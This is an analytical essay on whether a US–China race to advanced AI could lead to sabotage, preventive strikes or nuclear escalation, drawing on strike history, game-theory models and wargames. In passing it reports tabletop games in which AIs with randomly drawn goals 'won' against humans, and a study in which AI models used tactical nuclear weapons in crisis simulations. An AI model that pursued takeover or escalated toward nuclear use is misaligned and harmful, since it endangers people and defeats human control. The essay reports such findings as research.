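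Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got essentially the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. The estimate is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size. Rerunning the code cannot show whether the original researchers chose the right cases or variables.

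The result on retaliation seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's account of American restraint towards China and North Korea, but both can be right. Fear of retaliation may have led leaders to hold back in a few cases without producing a clear pattern across all of them. More importantly for AI, retaliation in most of these cases would not have been nuclear.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

If the target has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally is likely to intervene, *r* × *N* is close to zero and the rule becomes

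q × s × D > K

Past attacks can therefore show how leaders weigh a growing threat against the ordinary harms of war. Most of the leaders who attacked ran almost no risk of nuclear war, so their decisions don't show how much of that risk a leader would accept.

Fuhrmann lists a few cases in which the target did have nuclear weapons. Some influential Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona plant after the Osiraq raid. None of these cases led to an attack, but that is weak evidence of restraint. Even if governments that got this far attacked half the time, there would be a one in eight chance that all three held back. Libya also seems to have lacked the means to act alone, since it asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help and neither was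 interested.

Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, but they did not come close to hitting it. Iraq was already fighting a US-led coalition, so it had less to lose than a state at peace. A state already fighting over Taiwan would likewise be bearing most of *K* before it attacked an AI project.

Two differences make an attack on an American or Chinese AI project less likely than the history of strikes on nuclear programs suggests. Either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to hit far more targets than in Iraq or Syria. But when China tested a bomb in 1964, the United States could rely on its much larger arsenal to deter China from using it. A leader who believes that a rival's superintelligence will make his arsenal useless can't rely on deterrence, so he may be willing to accept a higher risk than Kennedy was.

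The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to covert sabotage than to missile strikes. For covert sabotage, *r* may be small even if the victim has nuclear weapons. The record suggests that a sufficiently frightened state will sabotage a rival's project if it thinks this will work.

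## Game-theory models of racing, sabotage and first strikes

A decision rule for a single leader takes the rival's behaviour as given, but in a race each state reacts to what it expects the other to do, and two governments that both want peace can still end up at war. Game theorists study this by assigning each side a payoff for every combination of choices and looking for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

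### Why states fight when both would lose

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, published thirty years before his chapter on AGI, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the second (40 minus 10), so any split that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both.

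Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might miss such a deal. The first is secrecy. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew their army was better than Russia thought, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. A government with a powerful secret AI would have the same difficulty. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when power is about to shift.

Suppose two states dispute something that yields 10 a year for ever, and both value each year at 90 percent of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 100. The trailing state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only 10 percent from next year. Each side loses 20 by fighting, and the winner takes the whole stream. Fighting now is therefore worth 30 to each state, while a permanent even split would be worth 50 to each. But nobody can hold the leading state to the split. By next year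 the trailing state would expect to lose more from a war than it could gain, so the leader could take everything from then on. The most the leader can offer today is all of this year's 10. The trailing state attacks because war is worth 30 to it and peace is worth at most 10.

In this example, the trailing state attacks whenever it expects to lose less than 40 from war. If an attack were certain to cause a nuclear war, with losses of 500, the state would not attack. But if an attack brings conventional losses of 10 and only a risk of nuclear war, the state attacks if it puts that risk below 6 percent.

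Neither state has misunderstood the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily a later attack. Before 1914, Russia could have promised not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war. Chinese leaders could likewise fear having to accept American terms over Taiwan without expecting an invasion.

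The leading state can sometimes prevent the attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, and a leader in AI might share computing power or models. In the example, even after conceding everything this year, the leader would have to share enough to keep the trailing state's chance of winning above about 42 percent, which would mean giving up most of its lead.

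Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things, as a decisive advantage in AI may seem to be, are really commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for the right to build superintelligence first, but the loser would have no assurance about how the winner would behave. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

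### Root's sequence of games

Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. These payoffs are invented but have the same structure as Root's. The American payoff comes first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
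| **US sabotages** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by sabotaging. It gets 8 instead of 6 if China cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, as critics of mutual assured AI malfunction expected.

Root then adds wonder weapons. In this version, a state that sabotages a cooperative rival also gets a weapon that raises its own payoff by 10, to 18, and lowers the rival's by 10, to −10. The equilibrium stays the same but is harder to escape, because the gain from betraying a cooperative rival rises from 2 to 12.

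Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often helps cooperation, because each side can punish the other in later rounds for cheating in this one. With the original payoffs, a threat to answer any betrayal with permanent sabotage sustains cooperation if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. With the wonder weapon, that threshold rises to three-quarters.

Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the race less stable. A likely reason is that a breakthrough can end the game. If the chance of that is 30 percent in each round, a state that would otherwise value the next round at 95 percent of this one values it at only about 67 percent, and the threat of future punishment no longer works. Fearon illustrates the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again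 doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

The third addition is preemptive strikes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives simple payoffs for a nuclear version:

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Peace is an equilibrium because retaliation would leave a state that struck first worse off than if it had kept the peace. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects an attack can reduce the damage by firing too. With these payoffs, striking is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above two-thirds. Multiplying every payoff by ten would make nuclear war far worse but leave that threshold unchanged. Weaker retaliation would lower it. For example, if AI reduced the attacker's loss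 from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to one-third. If a first strike left the attacker better off than peace did, striking would be the best choice whatever the other side did.

Fearon thinks two states that both prefer peace and only need to reassure each other should be able to avoid war by talking. That is persuasive in peacetime, but less so when leaders have ten minutes to decide and suspect that hackers have compromised their communications. He takes large first-strike advantages more seriously. If attacking first instead of second raises either state's chance of winning a stake of 100 from 30 to 70 percent, no peaceful division is stable unless the two sides' costs of war add up to more than 40. Even so, he found that leaders in July 1914 did not reason that one side would always want to attack.

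Root's last model adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These could make it worthwhile to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. In the first table, suppose sabotage by either state also lowers both payoffs by *d*. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 8 − *d*, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once *d* exceeds 2, or 12 with the wonder weapon. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium however large *d* is, because a state can't remove the danger by stopping alone.

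### Accelerating or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries without sabotage. Each country chooses only whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety, and one of them is certain to get it. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk.

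A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

For an example not taken from the paper, let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3. The left side is then 16. The table shows one country's payoff when the cost is below that threshold and when it is above.

| What happens | c = 10 | c = 25 |
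|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When *c* is 25, the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

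The payoffs also imply how much trust restraint requires, though Abraham and colleagues do not calculate it. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

This is 64 percent when *c* is 25 and 10 percent when *c* is 160. Greater fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier to sustain but never makes it the only equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two countries to be able to verify each other's commitments.

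They also study a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round. One strategy is to hold back until the rival accelerates, then accelerate permanently. If *c* is 10 and both paces bring equal benefits before AGI arrives, this threat deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 62 percent. The gunslingers have no such protection because the first shot ends their game, while a country that cheats for one round often won't have AGI by the end of it. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so an agreement that works when this takes two months may fail when it takes two years.

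The LessWrong post derives a similar condition for superintelligence. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the loss from a catastrophe. A mutual pause is stable if the chance of losing control of the AI exceeds

W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to remove the incentive to race. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is no model for AGI because a state can own nuclear weapons without using them, while building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. He thinks states will race unless they put the chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent.

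The post is correct that fear of losing the race does not affect the condition, but that fear does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71 percent. Ash's worry therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it means the inspections have to be better.

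### Where nuclear war enters the payoffs

Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers in *c*, along with misuse and loss of control. In their model, nuclear war has no separate probability or level of harm, and the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. But a trailing state has the most reason to launch a preventive war when its rival is racing alone, while two racing states might start a war unintentionally during a crisis.

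A model's results depend greatly on which of these dangers it includes. The next table starts from the game in which *c* is 10 and adds an expected war loss of 20 in different places.

| When war threatens | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Both race |
| If either accelerates | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 | Both hold back, or both race |
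| Only if both accelerate | 60 | 66 | 34 | 30 | One races and the other yields |
| Only if one accelerates alone | 60 | 46 | 14 | 50 | Both hold back, or both race |

If war threatens only when both accelerate, the race becomes a game of chicken. Each government wants to look committed to racing so that the other will yield, but if both look committed, neither yields. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assume a fixed *c*. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

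If war is a risk only when one state gets ahead, each state has a reason to hold back but also a reason to keep up. A state then needs to be 72 percent confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, compared with 53 percent if war is a risk whenever any state accelerates.

Raising the expected cost of war from 20 to 2,000 doesn't change the equilibria, but lowering it to 5 leads both states to race in all four versions. If a war would cost 500, an expected cost of 5 corresponds to a 1 percent chance of war, and 20 to a 4 percent chance. Restraint may therefore depend on whether leaders put the risk of nuclear war at 1 percent or 4 percent, and nobody can reliably tell these apart.

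*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about fear. Because waiting does not make catastrophe less likely in its model, a worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AGI at an expected net loss. Suppose deploying is worth 20 and waiting is worth 5 before counting the catastrophe. An expected loss of 30 lowers these to −10 and −25, and the state still deploys. In the RAND game, two states can avoid the loss by both holding back. The models make different assumptions about whether restraint can make anyone safer, and neither can establish which assumption about AI and diplomacy is right.

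### Beliefs and behaviour

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose instead that Washington puts *c* at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing races regardless of what Washington does. Washington would prefer joint restraint but expects Beijing to race, so it races too. Washington would also race if Beijing put *c* at 25 but Washington didn't know it. A government that fears an AI catastrophe may therefore gain more from sharing its evidence with its rival than from collecting more.

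Such calculations show which beliefs would lead rational states to race, hold back or strike, but not which beliefs leaders actually hold. An observer can't infer those beliefs from behaviour alone, since two governments may race because they see little danger in it, or despite seeing great danger because they distrust each other. Better evidence about AI might change their minds in the first case, but in the second they would need inspections.

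Real leaders may also reason differently from the players in these games. Fearon notes that a rational leader who meets unexpected firmness should suspect that the enemy is militarily stronger than he thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in an international crisis, although they often changed their minds about the enemy's willingness to fight. If the United States stood firm in a crisis because it had a new AI-enabled weapon, Chinese leaders might therefore see stubbornness rather than a sign of military strength.

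## What players did in exercises and tabletop games

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials in an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. In a game-theoretic model, the theorist decides in advance how much each side would lose in a war, but players in an exercise have to judge that for themselves. They may also misread each other or give in to a persuasive colleague, as real officials do.

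### Two Moonshots

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency. After two hours, they recommend what the president should do. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run nine scenarios 52 times in all, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players per run.

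*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an "entente" with China. (Amodei uses the same word for a coalition that would keep China behind.)

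These results fit Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. But the players brought their own beliefs, and those who already distrusted China may have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND's summary does not give the number of players who took each side.

The second turn is also relevant to Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The players might have had such a monopoly, but they first wanted to know whether the advantage would last. Many of their proposals were for domestic U.S. measures, such as looser energy regulations and access to classified data for AI companies. RAND's summary reports no nuclear threats or use.

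### Cyber Surprise and the problem of attribution

Players were more willing to escalate in another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials took part in six sessions in 2025, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the scenario, China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As it patches Chinese networks, American spies lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

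Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO, or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", referring to that access rather than to nuclear weapons. The article mentions no nuclear threats.

The players were motivated partly by China repairing its own software, even though that is a defensive act. The scenario also put the United States behind in an important kind of AI, so it gives some idea of how experienced officials might behave when their country is behind. They chose steps low on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, as the players in Abecassis's exercises did. But everyone played an American, so nobody had to deal with China's reply.

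The players proposed sabotage without knowing who was behind the cyberattacks. One explanation is that the sabotage was preventive, and LING MAO threatened the American position whoever had launched the attacks. Retaliation does require knowing who is responsible, and players in four runs of the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) needed to identify the attacker before they could settle on an international response.

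RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. In the scenario, China stirs up American anger over lost jobs and AI safety, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign attack quickly enough to respond, and the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures seemed inadequate. RAND's summary mentions no nuclear response. RAND scripted the physical attacks, so they show what its researchers consider worth preparing for, not what a player acting for Beijing would choose.

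### Breakwater

RAND designed a separate game, Breakwater, to study preventive attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about the timeline affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. A competitor might attack to protect its own lead or to keep the other side from reaching AGI first.

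RAND calls its findings initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they cannot yet support an estimate of how likely an attack is. RAND cites the danger of catastrophic escalation as a reason to study such attacks, but does not say in its summary whether players may use nuclear weapons. This could greatly affect the results, because if players know that nuclear weapons cannot be used, a missile strike on a data centre is a much safer move than it would be in reality.

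RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier, broader game about how national leaders would handle the development and spread of AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems. Leaders dealing with all of these problems might have reasons to avoid war that do not come up in a two-hour meeting about a Chinese breakthrough.

### The AI Futures Project's games

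In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, different players control governments, AI companies, the AI safety community and the AIs. The player who controls the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random, so those goals may or may not match what the AIs' makers intended.

One variant, called Optimal China, gives China a competent government that is alarmed about losing control of AI and also considers American dominance unacceptable. The game starts about nine months before superintelligence. One player reported that the AIs won easily. China wanted a treaty to pause AI development, but the United States was ahead and did not share its fear of losing control. China had less computing power and influence, and little to offer in return.

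During the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. The player did not say who fired the missiles or what provoked the attack, and mentioned no nuclear threats.

The strikes made Taiwan more important, because its new chips made up a larger share of the total. For example, if the world's stock of AI chips equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, each month's output adds 2.5 percent. If missiles destroy three-quarters of that stock, a month's output adds 10 percent to what is left. A strike meant to slow the race could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

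Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. China's restraint in the game resembles the General Secretary's in *AI 2027*, but the same organisation produced both the game and the scenario, and earlier games helped shape the scenario, so the game is not independent evidence that a real Chinese leader would hold back.

In another variant, the American government was the competent and alarmed one. It led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it would otherwise lose the race. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they feared opposing Washington. Comparing the variants suggests that alarm about AI does more good in the leading state than in the trailing one, but the evidence is weak because each variant was run only once.

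The AI Futures Project does not seem to have published a tally of how often its games end in war or nuclear use. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations but gives no tally either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of organisers who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In that game, at least four players, representing governments or companies such as Google and Baidu, race towards advanced AI. The organisers' impressions can show what tends to go wrong, but a tally would better show how often.

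### Few runs, no losses and a chosen timeline

Even with a good tally, it would take many games to learn much about nuclear war. If six groups play a scenario and none uses nuclear weapons, the true rate of nuclear use in that scenario could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 52 runs without nuclear use, the upper limit would be about 6 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 runs. The 13 or so players in a run don't count as 13 separate tests, because they hear the same arguments and influence one another.

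Players' decisions also have no real consequences, even when they recommend a missile strike. This probably makes some players bolder than they would be in office, while others may avoid nuclear weapons because they do not want to look reckless in front of colleagues. The exercises therefore seem a better guide to hacking and theft, which governments already carry out, than to nuclear use.

Two hours also gives players very little time to change their minds. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a longer exercise, which the Canadian think tank held over a full day in 2025 with the government's Privy Council Office. Even a day is short compared with the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy had nearly two weeks to reconsider his first ideas.

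Organisers choose how urgent the situation is. In Two Moonshots, a Chinese programme aims to reach AGI within 12 months, and in Optimal China, players have nine months until superintelligence. Players who had ten years could build more chip factories or negotiate in stages. Many might still want to sabotage the rival, but they would have less reason to do so immediately.

Telling players to settle a dispute on their own side's terms may do more to cause a war in a game than giving them any new weapon. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes a game in which two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute avoided war. They avoided it again after the designers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players had set their own aims in both games, but for a third game the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its terms.

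Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly varying one feature between groups. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds into 48 teams. The teams handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China over an AI-enabled weapon system, then learned that the weapon had not worked as intended. The experimenters randomly assigned each team a China that wanted to escalate or one that wanted to keep the status quo, so they could separate the effect of China's behaviour from the team's earlier opinions. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes how, in early 2023, it similarly varied the level of a rival's AI for players with at least ten years in national security. Neither study was about AGI, but RAND could use the same method in Two Moonshots by telling some groups that the first-mover advantage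 would last and others that it would not.

### Americans playing Beijing

The random assignment in *Human vs. Machine* shows how players respond to an aggressive China, not whether China would be aggressive. The scenario also sets China's behaviour in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise. When someone does play China, as in the AI Futures Project's game, that player may share American assumptions about AGI. If influential people in Beijing are as sceptical of superintelligence as Delaney suggests, a game in which both sides expect it to be decisive will make a preventive attack look more likely than it is. A game could also make an attack look less likely than it is, because an American playing a Chinese leader does not have to fear that his government will fall.

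Experts on China can help simulate it as an adversary, but George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) notes that they are scarce and have their own biases. It describes a NATO exercise on the Arctic that tested whether AI could simulate the adversary instead. An AI can play far more games than a panel of experts, though it may have absorbed the same biases from their writing.

AI players may also be readier to threaten nuclear war than real leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives a milder account of the same study, in which every game included nuclear signalling, but tactical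 use was less common and full-scale nuclear war was rare. The two accounts may differ because they count different things, such as whole games and individual decisions. The games were not about a race to AGI, and nobody has shown that these models choose as Chinese leaders would.

It would be more informative to have former officials in Beijing play their own government in the same scenario. They might play cautiously if they knew Americans would read the results, but they would at least start from Chinese beliefs about AGI.

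## Which attacks are expected to lead to nuclear use

Players in the exercises mostly chose hacking or theft to slow a rival's AI. Analysts disagree about whether a real crisis would lead to nuclear use, and about which attacks would be most likely to cause it.

Part of this disagreement is older than AI. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) compares two views of limited fighting between nuclear powers. In the "red-line" model, both sides fear nuclear war so much that a small attack carries a negligible risk of causing one. In the "brinkmanship" model, states use small attacks to frighten each other with the possibility that the conflict will escalate out of control, so every small attack carries some nuclear risk. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and illustrates it with two fictional conflicts over Taiwan, which he does not offer as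 predictions. One of them leads to a limited nuclear exchange that neither side intended.

A leader's belief in the red-line model can cause an attack. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash, who say leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they think force can save them without starting a general war. Suppose the real risk of nuclear war from a missile strike is 10 percent, and a leader will strike only if he thinks it is below 5 percent. Then every leader who strikes has underestimated the risk. Johnson cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied failures of deterrence and similarly concluded that an important cause was the aggressor's belief that he could control the risks.

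### The thresholds compared

The table sorts the main analyses by what their authors expect after each kind of attack. "Stated" means the authors state the expectation, and "inferred" means it seems to follow from something else they say.

| Attack | Could stay limited | Could escalate further |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Stated: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*; Mueller | Inferred: Johnson |
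| Open cyberattack | Inferred: Hendrycks and colleagues | Stated: Wildeford and Delaney, if the damage is great enough |
| Killing of researchers | Inferred: Delaney | Inferred: Mueller |
| Strikes on data centres or power plants on the rival's soil | Stated: Katzke and Futerman, as the attacker's hope | Stated: Delaney; Mazarr; CNAS |
| Attacks on chip factories in Taiwan | Inferred: Katzke and Futerman | Inferred: Johnson; Rendall and colleagues |
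| Threats to nuclear command | None | Stated: Brundage; Geist and Lohn; Goldstein and Salib |

Killing researchers is the type of attack these analyses cover least. Mueller expects the response to any attack to depend on how outrageous it is as well as how destructive. Murdering a famous scientist in California would cause extreme outrage but would not damage the American nuclear arsenal. The nearest precedent is the killing of several nuclear scientists in Iran between 2010 and 2020, which Iran and most outside experts link to Israel. Iran did not go to war over these killings, but it was the weaker state and had no nuclear weapons. A superpower would probably retaliate more forcefully, though it is hard to see why it would use nuclear weapons.

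Attacks on the same level of an escalation ladder can have very different consequences. Hendrycks and his co-authors put a strike on a data centre at the same level as a strike on the power plant that supplies it. But the plant may also supply a city, and the one in *AI 2027*, at Tianwan, is nuclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because hackers could do enough damage.

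The United States would see an attack on Taiwan's chip factories as sparing both countries' home territory, but China regards Taiwan as its own. The nuclear danger would come more from American and Chinese forces fighting at close range in the surrounding war than from the loss of the factories. Mueller notes that either side might then threaten the other's AI industry to force concessions, even if the war had started for other reasons.

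Threats to nuclear command are the only threats that no analysis expects to stay limited. Fearon points out that hackers could disable a command system only temporarily, so an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. A state that finds intruders in its command network therefore has reason to expect missiles soon, even if the intruders were only spying. In 2018, American policy listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response.

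### Crises as bidding in risk

Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which a state without nuclear weapons generally cannot do. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful fighter usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. A state bids by making nuclear war more likely, for example by putting missiles on alert or even using a few nuclear weapons. Its rival must then accept more risk or give in.

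A nuclear-armed state can keep escalating even after its conventional forces have lost. How much each side cares about the dispute therefore matters at least as much as which has the better army. This is why North Korea can resist demands from far larger and richer countries.

A simple calculation, which is not Fearon's, shows how this helps a weaker state. Let *V* be what a state loses by conceding and *N* what it loses in a nuclear war. If standing firm would make the rival back down but carries a chance *r* of nuclear war, the state should stand firm as long as

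r < V / N

Suppose an AI leader demands that a weaker nuclear power replace its government. On a scale where each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the weaker state would lose 60 by conceding, and the leader would lose only 5 by dropping the demand. The weaker state will therefore accept up to a 60 percent risk of nuclear war, and the leader only 5 percent. The leader should back down first, even if it has far better drones and a much larger economy.

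AI could reduce the leader's losses in a nuclear war, for instance by improving missile defence. But if those losses fell from 100 to 40, the leader would still accept a risk of only 12.5 percent. Its losses would have to fall to about 8 before it would accept as much risk as the weaker state. That would require nearly complete protection, which Fearon doubts AGI can provide.

This protects a weaker state only when it cares much more about the outcome than its rival does. In a dispute over a distant island or a trade rule, the AI leader might care just as much and could win. Fearon limits his claim to vital interests.

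An attempt to stop an AI project is more dangerous in this respect. The trailing state may think its survival depends on stopping the project, and the leading state may think the same about finishing it. If conceding would be 60 percent as bad as nuclear war for both states, neither has to back down until the risk of war reaches 60 percent. Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if China had seriously delayed American AI, which implies that China would probably care more about the outcome. Nobody knows in advance which state cares more, and each government has an incentive to exaggerate how much it cares.

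Better warning systems might not make brinkmanship safer. Johnson borrows Robert Jervis's point that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Leaders who trust AI to tell a real attack from a false alarm may likewise push crises further than they would without it.

### What has followed cyberattacks

Past cyberattacks support the view that covert sabotage usually stays limited. Iran did not go to war after Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia, caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide, and the United States responded with sanctions and later with criminal charges. In one exception, in May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using. But the two sides were already fighting, and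 Hamas had no nuclear weapons.

In survey experiments reported in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider also found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that did the same harm. This makes it easier for a president to show restraint after cyber sabotage, though he might not follow public opinion in a crisis.

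*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), tested the more dangerous case of attacks on nuclear command. In a war game with 580 players, fear that their own command systems were vulnerable did not make players rush to fire first. Players who were confident they could hack the enemy's systems were more inclined to attack its nuclear forces. Players whose own systems were vulnerable were also more willing to delegate or automate launch authority.

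These results weaken the claim that hacking nuclear command would lead directly to a launch. The more likely danger is that the attacker becomes overconfident, or that the victim loosens control over its weapons and has an accident weeks later. An AI leader with excellent hackers would be especially prone to this overconfidence.

Past cyberattacks are less useful for predicting what would follow a very destructive one. States choose targets partly by guessing what the victim will tolerate, so most past attacks were ones the attackers expected to get away with. An attack that ruined a country's most important AI project, or blacked out a region for a month, would be very different from those.

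### Conventional strikes on nuclear-armed states

Ukraine has struck Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, many times since 2022. In May 2024 it attacked a radar that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025 it launched drones from trucks smuggled close to Russian airfields, and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions this raid to show how easily a state can smuggle weapons into an enemy's territory, but it also shows that a state can lose part of its nuclear force to a conventional attack without using the rest.

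India and Pakistan are a closer parallel because both have nuclear weapons. On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

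These conflicts make it hard to argue that a missile landing on a nuclear power's soil will always start a nuclear war. But they do not show whether the red-line or the brinkmanship model is right. If each of three such conflicts carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, for example, there would be an 86 percent chance that all three ended without one. Johnson also warns that research on the subject relies too heavily on India and Pakistan and on the Cold War superpowers.

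Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in March 2026 did not lead to nuclear use either. But the buildings were not on American soil, and the United States was already fighting Iran, so the attacks are weak evidence of how it would respond if China bombed a site in Texas in peacetime that American leaders thought the AI race depended on.

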